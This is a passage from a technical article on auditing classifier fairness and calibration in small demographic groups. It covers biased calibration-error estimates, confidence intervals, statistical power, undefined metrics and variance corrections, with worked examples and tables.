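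|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The better model's raw ICI is three times as high with 500 patients as with 32,000, although its true calibration is the same. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a raw ICI of 1.20 with 500 patients. If one group had 500 patients and another had 32,000, their raw ICIs would differ by 0.86 points and their corrected ICIs by 0.28. The poorer model needs less correction because its calibration curve is further from the diagonal.

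In simulations with a perfectly calibrated model, global inversion removed 52% to 66% of the bias, depending on how the curve was smoothed. It also reduced the bias with miscalibrated models, but the typical error of a single estimate hardly changed and sometimes rose by a tenth. The correction is therefore more useful for comparing groups of different sizes than for measuring one group precisely. Folding also inflates absolute gaps in other measures, such as sensitivity.

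### Gaps that came from tied scores

A false gap in calibration can come from a programming error as well as from sampling. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether a detector of manipulated videos was equally well calibrated across groups of people. A preliminary version of the study had reported significant gaps by gender, age and skin appearance, but they disappeared when Biswas corrected an error in the program that calculated ECE.

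Biswas had recalibrated the detector with isotonic regression, which replaces scores with a rising series of steps, so many video frames ended up with identical scores. To make equal-mass bins, the program had to divide these tied frames between bins, and it did so in row order. The rows were sorted by label, so some bins contained only real frames and others only fakes. In one case, nearly every frame had a score of 0.838 and 83.0% of the frames were fake, so the true error was 0.8 points, but the program computed 26.8.

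Breaking ties at random fixed the fault. The ECE for middle-aged people, the worst group, fell from 11.5 to 6.6 points, and the confidence intervals for all the gaps now included zero. But the test covered only 70 people, so this does not show that the detector is equally calibrated for everyone. The interval for the gap between the worst age group and the whole sample ran from −1.8 to 6.2 points.

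*KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, calculates each group's ECE with both equal-width and equal-mass bins and reports whether the two results agree. This comparison could reveal a fault like the one Biswas found, because equal-width bins keep tied scores together, but it would not reveal small-sample bias, which affects both kinds of bin.

### Measures that keep the sign

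A measure that keeps the sign of the calibration error avoids folding, which counts chance errors in either direction as positive. The simplest such measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of people with the outcome divided by the sum of everyone's scores. A ratio above 1, such as the 1.23 found for the ADNEX tumour model, means that the scores are too low overall. The ratio's average over many samples does not depend on the size of the group, but the ratio varies more from sample to sample in a small group.

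However, real errors can cancel out too. In the table for group B, the scores add up to 200 and 200 people have the outcome, so the ratio is exactly 1 whether or not the differences within bins are real. Lane also describes a signed version of ECE, which leaves out the absolute value. It has the same limitation because the weighted differences add up to the overall fraction of people with the outcome minus the average score, however the tester chooses the bins.

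The calibration intercept and slope give more detail. They come from fitting a straight line to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score

A perfectly calibrated score has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Statisticians usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, so a positive intercept means the scores are too low overall. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, often because the model has fitted chance patterns in its training data. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0, people who score 10% have a true risk of 15%, and people who score 90% have a true risk of 85%. *Analysis of endometrial histopathological classifications and associated factors in infertile women* reports a slope of 0.81 for a model of endometrial lesions and attributes it to mild overfitting.

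The calibration slope is easy to misread on its own. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration. But a miscalibrated model can have a slope of exactly 1. This happens if a model doubles everyone's odds, so that a true risk of 10% becomes a score of 18% and a true risk of 50% becomes 67%. The error then appears only in the intercept, which is −0.69.

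The calibration intercept and slope are less noisy than estimates from 10 or 15 separate bins because there are only two numbers to estimate per group. But they can miss errors that do not follow a straight line, such as scores that are wrong only in the middle of the range.

### Calibration curves with intervals

A calibration curve for each group shows where the scores are wrong and in which direction. The simplest version divides a group into ten equal parts by score and plots the fraction of each part that had the outcome against its average score. Confidence intervals help distinguish a group whose scores are about right from one with too little data. A narrow interval around the diagonal means that any error is small, while a wide one means that the error could be large.

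ECE depends on the share of people who receive each score as well as on how reliable the scores are. No correction for noise removes this dependence, but comparing calibration curves avoids it. Suppose scores above 0.5 are 10 percentage points too high in both groups and all other scores are right. If 10% of A and 40% of B score above 0.5, the true calibration error is 1 point in A and 4 points in B, even though the two curves are identical and a given score means the same thing in either group.

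Ordinary confidence intervals apply to one point at a time. If a perfectly calibrated group has ten independent bins, each with a 95% interval, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the diagonal. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses wider intervals that hold for all comparisons at once. Its method finds sets of similar cases in one part of the data, then uses a separate part to estimate the signed error in each set and the difference in that error between two groups. It reports an error or difference only if the interval excludes zero.

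Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, also split their data when testing skin-cancer models. They trained further models on one part to predict where the scores would be too high or too low, then checked these predictions on the other part. Chance errors in the second part do not systematically match the predictions, so they do not add up as they do in ECE. One of their datasets had 603 images, 95 of them melanomas, but too few images from patients with darker skin to test those groups.

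Researchers often use the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for a single summary of calibration, recalculating the measure on many random resamples of the data. Folding also affects the resampled values of a raw ICI, which are always above zero, so the interval excludes zero even if the model is perfectly calibrated. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error was small. They derived an interval for the squared error that can include zero.

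### Calibrated scores that say little about anyone

Calibration alone is not enough, because a score that gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between people.

In the deepfake study, Biswas used known labels to recalibrate three detectors separately for each program that had generated the fake videos. ECE fell to between 0.8 and 6 points in all 61 combinations, although AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.99. One detector ranked a generator's fakes worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.43, but had an ECE of 2.4 points after recalibration.

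Petersen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing both how well the scores are calibrated in each group and how well they separate people with the outcome from people without it. They mainly use AUROC to measure separation. Scores can be well calibrated but separate people poorly, or the reverse.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome (counted as 1 or 0). It combines calibration and how informative the scores are into one number, so it is a poor substitute for measuring them separately. It also depends on the base rate. If everyone receives their group's base rate as a score, the Brier score is 0.09 in group A and 0.24 in group B. Lower values are better, so the predictions appear much worse in B, although the scores are perfectly calibrated and equally uninformative in both groups.

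## How precisely can performance on a small group be measured?

Sampling error affects every measure of performance, and its size depends on how many people are in the measure's denominator. The example test set has 500 members of group B, but only 200 of them have the outcome, so sensitivity in B is estimated from 200 people. Specificity is estimated from the other 300, and PPV from the 190 members the classifier flags.

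A 95% confidence interval expresses this error. If a tester drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a fraction x observed in n people, the simplest version is the Wald interval:

x ± 1.96 × √(x(1 − x) / n)

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.0% ± 2.5 (950 people) | 80.0% ± 5.5 (200 people) |
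| Specificity | 90.0% ± 0.6 (8,550) | 90.0% ± 3.4 (300) |
| PPV | 47.1% ± 2.4 (1,615) | 84.2% ± 5.2 (190) |
| Accuracy | 89.0% ± 0.6 (9,500) | 86.0% ± 3.0 (500) |

B's high base rate makes the estimate of its sensitivity more precise. If B had A's base rate of 10%, only 50 people in B would have the outcome, and the interval for its sensitivity would widen to ±11 points.

The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's value, because it includes the error in both. For sensitivity, the interval for the gap is ±√(2.5² + 5.5²), or about ±6 points. The observed gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of up to about six points in either direction. Adding people to A would hardly narrow the interval, because B alone contributes ±5.5 points.

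Testers sometimes miss a real gap between two groups because they take overlapping intervals to mean there is no real difference. If the classifier found 146 of the 200 people in B, its sensitivity there would be 73%, with an interval from 67% to 79%. That overlaps A's interval, which runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. But the interval for the gap itself would run from 0.3 to 13.7 points, which excludes zero.

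### Intervals near 0% and 100%

The Wald interval estimates the uncertainty in an observed fraction x from x itself, which is unreliable when x is close to 0 or 1. If a classifier finds all 20 people with the outcome in a group, x(1 − x) is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% would find all 20 in 36% of samples, so the interval would exclude the true sensitivity at least 36% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

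Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the Wald interval's failures are more widespread than statisticians had realised, and that textbook rules about when it is safe to use are misleading. For small samples, they recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval.

The Wilson interval contains every true value that would make the observed count unsurprising. It takes the standard error from each candidate value, not from the observed fraction. For k successes among n people it is:

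[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method that starts from a distribution over possible values and updates it with the data, is 88% to 100%. For B's 160 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0% and the Wald interval is 74.5% to 85.5%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

The bootstrap can give the same misleadingly narrow interval as the Wald method when a group is very small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from census income data. One subgroup had two people in the test set, and the model predicted a high income for neither. The Wald interval for the gap in selection rates ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points. The bootstrap gave the same interval because the subgroup's selection rate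 was zero in every resample. A Bayesian interval was much wider, from −19 to 49 points.

### How many people a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. For sensitivities s₁ and s₂ in two groups, the number of people with the outcome needed in each is about:

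(1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 75% takes about 1,090 people with the outcome in each group. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many.

If one group is far larger than the other, its term in the square brackets drops out. The smaller group then needs about 590 people with the outcome, assuming it has the lower sensitivity. No amount of data on the larger group can reduce this further. The base rate determines how many people a tester must include to find them:

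| Base rate | Group size for 1,090 with the outcome | Group size for 590 with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,900 | 5,900 |
| 40% | 2,725 | 1,475 |

In the example test set, a true five-point gap would produce a significant result only about 32% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 35,000 people instead of 10,000, with the same group shares and base rates.

Low power also distorts the gaps that testers do find. In the example, an observed gap must reach about 6.5 points to be significant, so every significant result would exaggerate a true gap of five points.

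The required size also depends on the statistical method. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) considered a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is five percentage points more accurate on sentences that match gender stereotypes. Showing this difference with 95% confidence would take 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as in the largest dataset then available. But this figure uses a bound that holds for any sample size and assumes the largest possible variance. With the usual formula, about 3,140 sentences, slightly fewer than the 3,160 in that dataset, would give 80% power even in the worst case, where accuracy is near 50%.

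### Group sizes in medical data

A test of the clinical audit procedure *KAISEN* on simulated patients shows how quickly groups become too small. The patients fell into 78 groups defined by characteristics such as race, income and insurance, or by pairs of them. According to the paper, detecting a five-point gap in equalized odds (the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate) with 80% power requires about 8,000 patients per group. None of the groups had that many. The median group had 308 patients in the test data, 54 groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. But the simulation generated only 12,000 patients at a time, including those used for training, so the shortfall was largely due to the simulation's size.

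The figure of 8,000 is also doubtful. The paper's table gives a power of 73% at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, so 80% power would take roughly 9,500. The same table lists 1.6 points as the smallest detectable gap at 8,000 patients, which contradicts the 73% power for a five-point gap. If the 1.6-point figure is right, about 800 patients per group would be enough to detect a five-point gap with 80% power.

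A separate calculation in *KAISEN* gives a smallest detectable gap for each characteristic, based on the number of patients with the outcome in its smallest group:

| Characteristic | Patients with the outcome in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap (points) | Largest observed gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 149 | 15 | 3 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 112 | 17 | 10 | 16 of 16 |
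| Insurance | 39 | 29 | 51 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 33 | 11 | 0 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 60 | 27 | 11 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 3 | 102 | 70 | Not tested |

The observed gap of 11 points for age was far below what the data could reliably detect, so it is not evidence that the model works equally well at every age. For race and insurance combined, a gap would have to exceed 100 points to be detectable, which is impossible.

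The detectable gaps are rough guides, however. For disability, the observed gap was well below the supposed limit of detection but was still significant for every disease. The formula overestimates the smallest detectable gap because it treats the larger group as no bigger than the smaller one. It also leaves out the false positive rate, which is calculated from more patients.

Real medical datasets also have subgroups with too few positive cases. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 45,602 women, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. In one subgroup with 35 positive cases, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than with human readers alone, but the interval ranged from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

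*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of commercial AI for radiology, applied the Wilson formula to published tests of tuberculosis detectors. It found that 67% of the datasets were at risk of being too small to compare men with women, usually two of the largest groups in a dataset.

A sample that is large enough overall can include very few people from a minority. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives 511 patients as the recommended minimum for developing a model of kidney injury. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have the outcome.

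### Undefined values and coarse steps

If nobody in a group has the outcome, sensitivity for that group is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. PPV is undefined for the same reason if the classifier flags nobody in the group. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) counts how many of the possible confusion matrices leave each measure undefined. A group of n people has (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 possible matrices, or 286 for a group of ten.

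| Measure | Undefined matrices | In a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, selection rate | 0 | 0 |
| F1 calculated from the counts | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity, specificity, PPV, NPV | n + 1 | 11 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 4n | 40 |
| F1 calculated from PPV and sensitivity | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 66 |

Sensitivity is undefined when all n people lack the outcome. The number of false positives can then be anything from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 possible confusion matrices.

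Some matrices are much more likely than others, so these counts do not show how often a tester will get an undefined value. Sensitivity is undefined when nobody in the group has the outcome, which is the case in 11 of the 286 matrices (4%). But in a group of ten, the chance that nobody has the outcome is 35% with a base rate of 10% and 0.6% with a base rate of 40%. A group with a low base rate is therefore more likely to be left out of a comparison of sensitivities.

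In *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease*, the model predicted failure to respond to a drug. Two of the 22 patients under 16 did not respond, but the model flagged none of the 22. PPV was therefore undefined and sensitivity was 0%, while accuracy was 91% and AUROC was 1. The sensitivity estimate is very imprecise because it rests on two patients, and its Wilson interval runs from 0% to 66%. Some software also prints zero for undefined values, so readers can mistake an undefined PPV for a PPV of 0%.

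Small groups also limit the values a measure can take. A group with seven people who have the outcome can have an observed sensitivity of 71% or 86%, but nothing in between. If the reference group's sensitivity is 80% and the audit allows a gap of five points, the model must fail the audit for this group, however good it is.

In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, the over-50 group had between 9 and 13 diabetic patients, depending on how the researchers split the data. One more correct prediction among them would raise sensitivity by 8 to 11 points. Across five splits, the debiasing method reduced the gap between age groups by 2.5 points on average, but the results varied by more than that between splits.

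These effects, which Briscoe and colleagues call "sample-size-induced bias", are not statistical bias in the usual sense. If a tester leaves out the samples where sensitivity is undefined, the average measured sensitivity over the remaining samples equals the true sensitivity, but the measurement from any single sample can be far from it.

The MATCH test checks whether a group's score would be surprising if the classifier had the same rates in that group as in a reference group. Suppose accuracy is 75% in the reference group and 80% in a group of 100 people. At the reference rate, the expected number of correct predictions is 75, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The chance of 80 or fewer is about 90%, so the group's score is high but not surprising. For sensitivity, the test averages over the possible numbers of people with the outcome, since that number also varies between samples.

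When used to compare groups, the test treats the reference group's rates as exact, so it raises too many false alarms when that group is also small, a problem Briscoe and colleagues leave to future work. It also does not adjust for base rates. A group of 500 with A's rates would have an accuracy as low as B's 86% only about 2% of the time, so the test would flag B for a gap that comes entirely from B's base rate.

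### Tests that adapt to group size

Many audits compare a gap with a fixed limit, such as ten points, regardless of group size. Ferrara and colleagues instead use a test that depends on the counts. For a gap in selection rates, they count the selected and unselected people in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test. Otherwise, they treat every combination of the four proportions as equally likely at first, then update these probabilities with the data. They draw many combinations from the updated distribution and calculate the gap in each. The middle 95% of these gaps form an interval, and they judge the group to be unfairly treated if the interval excludes zero. The same method works for sensitivity if the test includes only people with the outcome.

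The new test was tried on several datasets, with 20 random splits into training and test data. For some small groups in the COMPAS data, using the fixed limit led to a finding of unfairness in about half of the splits, while using the new test led to one in all of them. In the census data, the new test also detected a gap for a large group, even though the gap did not exceed the fixed limit. Switching methods at a count of 30 produced 1,097 findings of unfairness over all groups and splits. Using the Wald test almost everywhere produced 1,159, and the extra findings were probably false alarms from very small groups.

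A group can be too small for any result to be significant. Suppose a lender refuses 90% of all applicants. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group must then have at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can detect that the lender disadvantages it. If the group's members were refused at the general rate, the chance of all 35 being refused would be 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one direction of a two-sided test. If the lender refuses half of all applicants, 9 refusals in a group of 10 are enough.

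If the general refusal rate is 30%, 6 refusals out of 10 are enough to meet the test's threshold. But at that rate, 6 or more would occur by chance 4.7% of the time, so the test can be more lenient for very small groups than its nominal error rate suggests.

Reaching the minimum size does not give a group much protection. If the lender's true acceptance rate for the group of 35 is 5%, half the general rate, the chance that all 35 are refused is only 17%, so the test would miss the difference 83% of the time.

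The choice of test can matter as much as the number of people. In *FairTree*, Debelak (2026) simulated an essay-marking model whose errors were shifted for a minority in a sample of 500. One test compared the groups' average squared errors, and another summed the signed errors.

| Size of the minority | Detected by squared errors | Detected by signed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 32% |
| 100 | 28% | 91% |
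| 150 | 37% | 99% |

The signed test probably does better because a moderate shift in one direction moves the average error much more than the average squared error. Its advantage would be smaller if the model's marks for the minority were erratic but right on average.

### Gaps within an acceptable limit

A test of whether a gap is exactly zero can give a statistically significant result for a gap of half a percentage point in a very large group, even if that gap is too small to matter in practice. In a small group, the test can miss a serious gap, and readers may take the lack of a significant result as proof of fairness.

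*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses the first problem by testing whether the gap exceeds an allowed limit that the auditor sets in advance. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* addresses the second by putting the burden of proof on the claim of equality. An equivalence test concludes that two groups have comparable performance only if a 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within the limit. (The usual level is 90% because the test checks the two ends separately, each with a 5% risk of error.)

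The running example narrowly fails such a test. The observed sensitivities are identical, but the 90% interval for the gap is ±5.1 points, so the data don't rule out a true gap of five points or more. If both true sensitivities are 80%, a tester needs about 1,100 people with the outcome in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap that large.

For many small groups, the data will not establish whether a gap exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling these groups unresolved and reporting the group's size, the raw gap, its uncertainty interval and the smallest gap detectable with the data. An auditor can then collect more data or combine similar groups. If neither is possible, evidence about how the system reaches its decisions may still reveal discrimination, for instance if the system uses a feature that mainly stands in for race.

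### Verdicts that change when the interval contains the pass mark

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the trained model, test records and decision threshold fixed, and changed only how the computer ran the model. Companies often run models with less precise numbers because this is faster and cheaper. The scores then change slightly, and some people near the threshold receive a different decision.

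The audits covered predictions of income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. A model passed if the highest and lowest group rates differed by at most five points. The table shows how many verdicts changed when the models ran at reduced precision.

| Models | Interval contained five points | Interval did not |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a small neural network and a language model | 6 of 17 changed | 0 of 43 changed |
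| A second, larger language model | 2 of 5 changed | 0 of 15 changed |

Both changes for the larger model came from one audit that compared men and women on predicted employment. At full precision, the gap in selection rates was 5.7 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 7.0, and the model failed. In a common low-precision configuration, the gap was 4.2 points and the model passed. That configuration also raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold to select the original number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again, so the pass was not evidence of a fairer model. The audit used 20,000 records, so a verdict can be uncertain even with far more data than most small groups have.

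Zhang and Chu chose the split in the table's first row after seeing the results, but fixed the rule for the second row in advance. The intervals may be little more informative than the distance from the five-point pass mark, since the 17 verdicts closest to that mark in the first set of models also included all six that changed. The pattern had exceptions. At another decision threshold, a language model failed an equalized-odds test at full precision, with an interval from 6.5 to 8.1 points, wholly above the pass mark, but passed at low precision.

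Smaller changes to the arithmetic, which didn't affect the stored model, changed some decisions but no pass-or-fail verdicts in the main tests. But when the researchers weighted the records to represent the population, one gap moved from 4.999 to 5.01 points, enough to turn a pass into a fail.

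## How should gaps be summarised across many groups, some of them tiny?

A tester can report a single gap between two groups, but with dozens of groups people usually want one number that describes how much performance varies, so that they can compare models or decide whether to investigate further. The number of groups grows quickly when testers combine characteristics. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) get 2,592 groups from only six characteristics. Three of these have two values each, one has three, ethnic background has nine and nationality has twelve. Most of the groups will have few members in any test set.

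Common summaries include the gap between the best and worst groups, the groups' average distance from their mean, and the variance across groups. All of them are too high on average because sampling error adds to the measured differences between groups.

### Variation that comes from sampling alone

Suppose a model is right about 80% of people in each of 100 groups, and the test data include 50 people from each. The observed accuracies will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. Their average distance from the mean will be about 4.5 points, and the gap between the best and worst groups will be about 28 points, although all three measures would be zero if computed from the true accuracies.

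The largest gap compares the groups with the highest and lowest measured values, which may be extreme partly by chance, so it tends to grow with the number of groups. The average distance is too high because it ignores sign, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Expected calibration error has the same problem. The variance is also too high, and *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) derives the exact size of the excess.

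Let Y be a group's observed accuracy, μ its true accuracy and σ² the sampling variance of Y. With K groups, the observed variance is:

V = [sum of Y² − K × (mean of Y)²] / (K − 1)

The average square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so Y² is on average μ² + σ². If the groups' errors are independent, the mean of Y has a sampling variance of (sum of σ²) / K². On average, K × (mean of Y)² is therefore K × (mean of μ)² + (sum of σ²) / K. Putting both into the formula gives:

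expected V = true variance + [sum of σ² − (sum of σ²) / K] / (K − 1)

= true variance + average σ²

In the example, the true variance is zero and σ² is 0.0032 in every group, so the observed standard deviation is 5.7 points. If the true standard deviation were 5 points, the observed one would be about 7.5. The derivation requires groups that do not overlap, because groups such as "women" and "Black women" share some errors.

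Lum and colleagues also simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. They tried six summaries that are either standard in statistics or used by researchers or fairness software, and all six were too high on average.

The excess can mislead a tester about which characteristic matters. Suppose the same 5,000 people are divided into 15 age bands or 40 languages of equal size, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. The measured gap between the best and worst groups would average about 8 points by age and 15 by language. The tester would probably investigate language first, although neither characteristic affects accuracy.

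### Correcting the variance

Since the average excess equals the average sampling variance, a tester can estimate it and subtract it:

corrected variance = V − average of Y(1 − Y) / n

Here n is the number of people in each group's denominator. If the result is negative, the tester reports zero. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s to combine the results of separate experiments.

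The correction works poorly for the smallest groups. In a group of one, Y is 0 or 1, so Y(1 − Y) is zero and the formula subtracts nothing for the group with the most sampling error. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this for groups of two or more, but no formula can estimate the sampling variance from one person. Replacing negative results with zero also makes the average slightly too high again when the true variance is near zero.

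A tester who wants a confidence interval might apply the corrected formula to bootstrap resamples. This fails because the observed accuracies already contain sampling error, and resampling adds more. If Y* is a group's accuracy in a resample, its total variance is:

variance of Y* = μ(1 − μ)/n + μ(1 − μ)/n × (1 − 1/n)

The first term comes from drawing the test data, and the second comes from resampling them. For the 100 equal groups, the resampled accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8.0 points. The ordinary correction removes only one of the two terms, which leaves about 5.7 points, the same as in the original data without any correction.

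Lum and colleagues therefore propose a double-corrected estimator for use on each resample:

double-corrected variance = variance of Y* across groups − average of Y*(1 − Y*) × (2/n − 1/n²)

They tested all three versions on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and true accuracy was either 80% in every group or evenly spread from 10% to 90% across groups. The table gives the percentage of 95% bootstrap intervals that contained the true variance, over 1,000 repetitions.

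| Group sizes | True accuracy | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When accuracy was the same in every group, no interval that was uncorrected or corrected only once contained the true value. The double-corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time or were somewhat too cautious. But the simulation tested only equal accuracy and very large differences, so it does not show how well the intervals work when accuracy ranges from, say, 75% to 85%.

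Lum and colleagues then trained a model on the Adult dataset, 48,842 American census records from 1994, to predict who earned more than $50,000. In the test set, 86% of the people were white, 0.9% were in the "American Indian and Eskimo" category, and 0.1% were aged 86 to 95. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in sensitivity excluded zero for both race and age, which would suggest a real difference between groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

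An uncorrected interval excludes zero almost automatically, as bootstrap intervals for calibration error do. The corrected result doesn't show that the groups are equal either, because the smallest groups had too few people to rule out large gaps. The variance also weights every group equally and doesn't show which one has the problem, so testers still need each group's results.

The largest gap has no equally simple correction. A tester can instead simulate how large the gap would be if every group had the same true rate, and check whether the observed gap is larger. In the example of 100 groups, an observed gap of 28 points would not be unusual.

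### Eight defendants who reversed a result

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a popular tool that chooses a separate threshold for each group to make their selection rates more equal. Narla measured success by the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates and set no minimum group size. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American.

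Narla later recalculated the gaps, leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people. The table gives the gap in percentage points before and after the tool changed the thresholds. The second dataset is an American household survey with income as the outcome.

| Dataset and model | All groups | Groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 |
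| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 85.7 → 57.1 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Income, random forest | 29.0 → 19.3 | 27.6 → 17.7 |
| Income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

The tool seemed to widen the gap in four of the six cases with all groups included, but it narrowed the gap in all six without the small groups. Leaving those groups out removed only eight of the 1,235 defendants and 30 of the 20,000 people in the income test set.

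All three COMPAS gaps after the change are multiples of 1/7 (71.4% is 5/7 and 57.1% is 4/7). Comparing the seven Asian defendants with the one Native American defendant would produce such gaps, because a group of one can only have a selection rate of 0% or 100%. A different decision about one Asian defendant would move such a gap by 14 points.

The second set of results is better evidence about the larger groups, but it doesn't show how well the tool worked for the defendants it leaves out. The tool may have worked badly for them, because it set their groups' thresholds from very few training records.

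### Minimum sizes, weights and merged categories

A minimum group size keeps a handful of people from determining the summary, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* left out groups with fewer than 8 people when it examined PPV among women flagged by COMPAS. It found that PPV for white women over 45, a group of 27, was at least 12 points below the overall average. A minimum of 30 would have excluded them.

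A group that meets a minimum size of 30 can still give an imprecise result. Narla's income data included 33 Pacific Islanders, and at that size the 95% interval for a rate near 50% is ±17 points. The minimum should also apply to the measure's denominator, which for sensitivity includes only people with the outcome.

Some researchers keep small groups but give them less weight. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a criterion by Kearns and others that multiplies each group's gap from the overall rate by its group share:

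group share × |group's rate − overall rate| < limit

Kearns and colleagues included the weight because estimates for small groups are uncertain. But the weight also lowers the standard for those groups. With a limit of 0.01, group B in the running example, whose share is 5%, could have a rate 20 percentage points below the overall rate and still pass. A group with a share below 1% would pass even if the model were wrong about all its members and right about everyone else.

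The weight can also discourage data collection. If a developer adds more people from a group that the model serves badly, the group's share rises and the model may fail a test it passed before. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this rewards developers for leaving such groups underrepresented.

Merging small categories keeps everyone in the calculation, but assumes that the model treats the merged groups alike. Suppose a model finds 36 of 40 people with the outcome in one group and 5 of 10 in another. The groups' sensitivities are 90% and 50%, but the merged category's is 82%, which hides the low sensitivity in the smaller group. A category such as "Other" may also combine people who have little in common except that their groups are small in the data. Testers should choose categories before seeing the results, since otherwise they could make a gap disappear by merging a poorly served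 group with a well served one.

### Estimates that borrow from other groups

A tester can also report a separate estimate for each small group but improve it with data from other groups. Briscoe and colleagues propose cross-prior smoothing, which adds some imaginary people to a group's confusion matrix. These people are divided among the four counts in the same proportions as in a reference group, usually everyone else in the data:

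smoothed count = observed count + λ × fraction of the reference group with that result

The method then scales the counts back to the group's original size. λ is the number of imaginary people, and values of 5, 10 and 20 worked well in the experiments.

Suppose a group of ten has one true positive, three false negatives, one false positive and five true negatives, so its sensitivity is 25%. With group A as the reference and λ = 10, the smoothed sensitivity is (1 + 0.8) / (4 + 1), or 36%. Smoothing also moves the small group's base rate toward A's, from 40% to 25%, which affects measures such as PPV.

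Briscoe and colleagues tested the method by drawing samples of 5 to 150 people from larger groups in the COMPAS and census income data, then comparing the estimates with the full groups' values. Smoothing reduced the average squared error in every experiment. They found that λ values of 40 or more tended to do worse than 10, and they recommend a reference group of at least 100.

The method has a smaller average error, but it is unsuitable for testing equality because it pulls each group's estimate toward the reference. For selection rates, it shrinks the observed gap for a group of size n to n / (n + λ) of its original size. With λ = 10, a true gap of 20 points would appear on average as 15 points in a group of 30 and as 10 points in a group of 10, so smaller groups would look more fairly treated.

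Hierarchical models, which statisticians also call random-effects models, use the data to decide how much to borrow. In a simple version, the estimate for each group is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate, and the weight on its own rate is:

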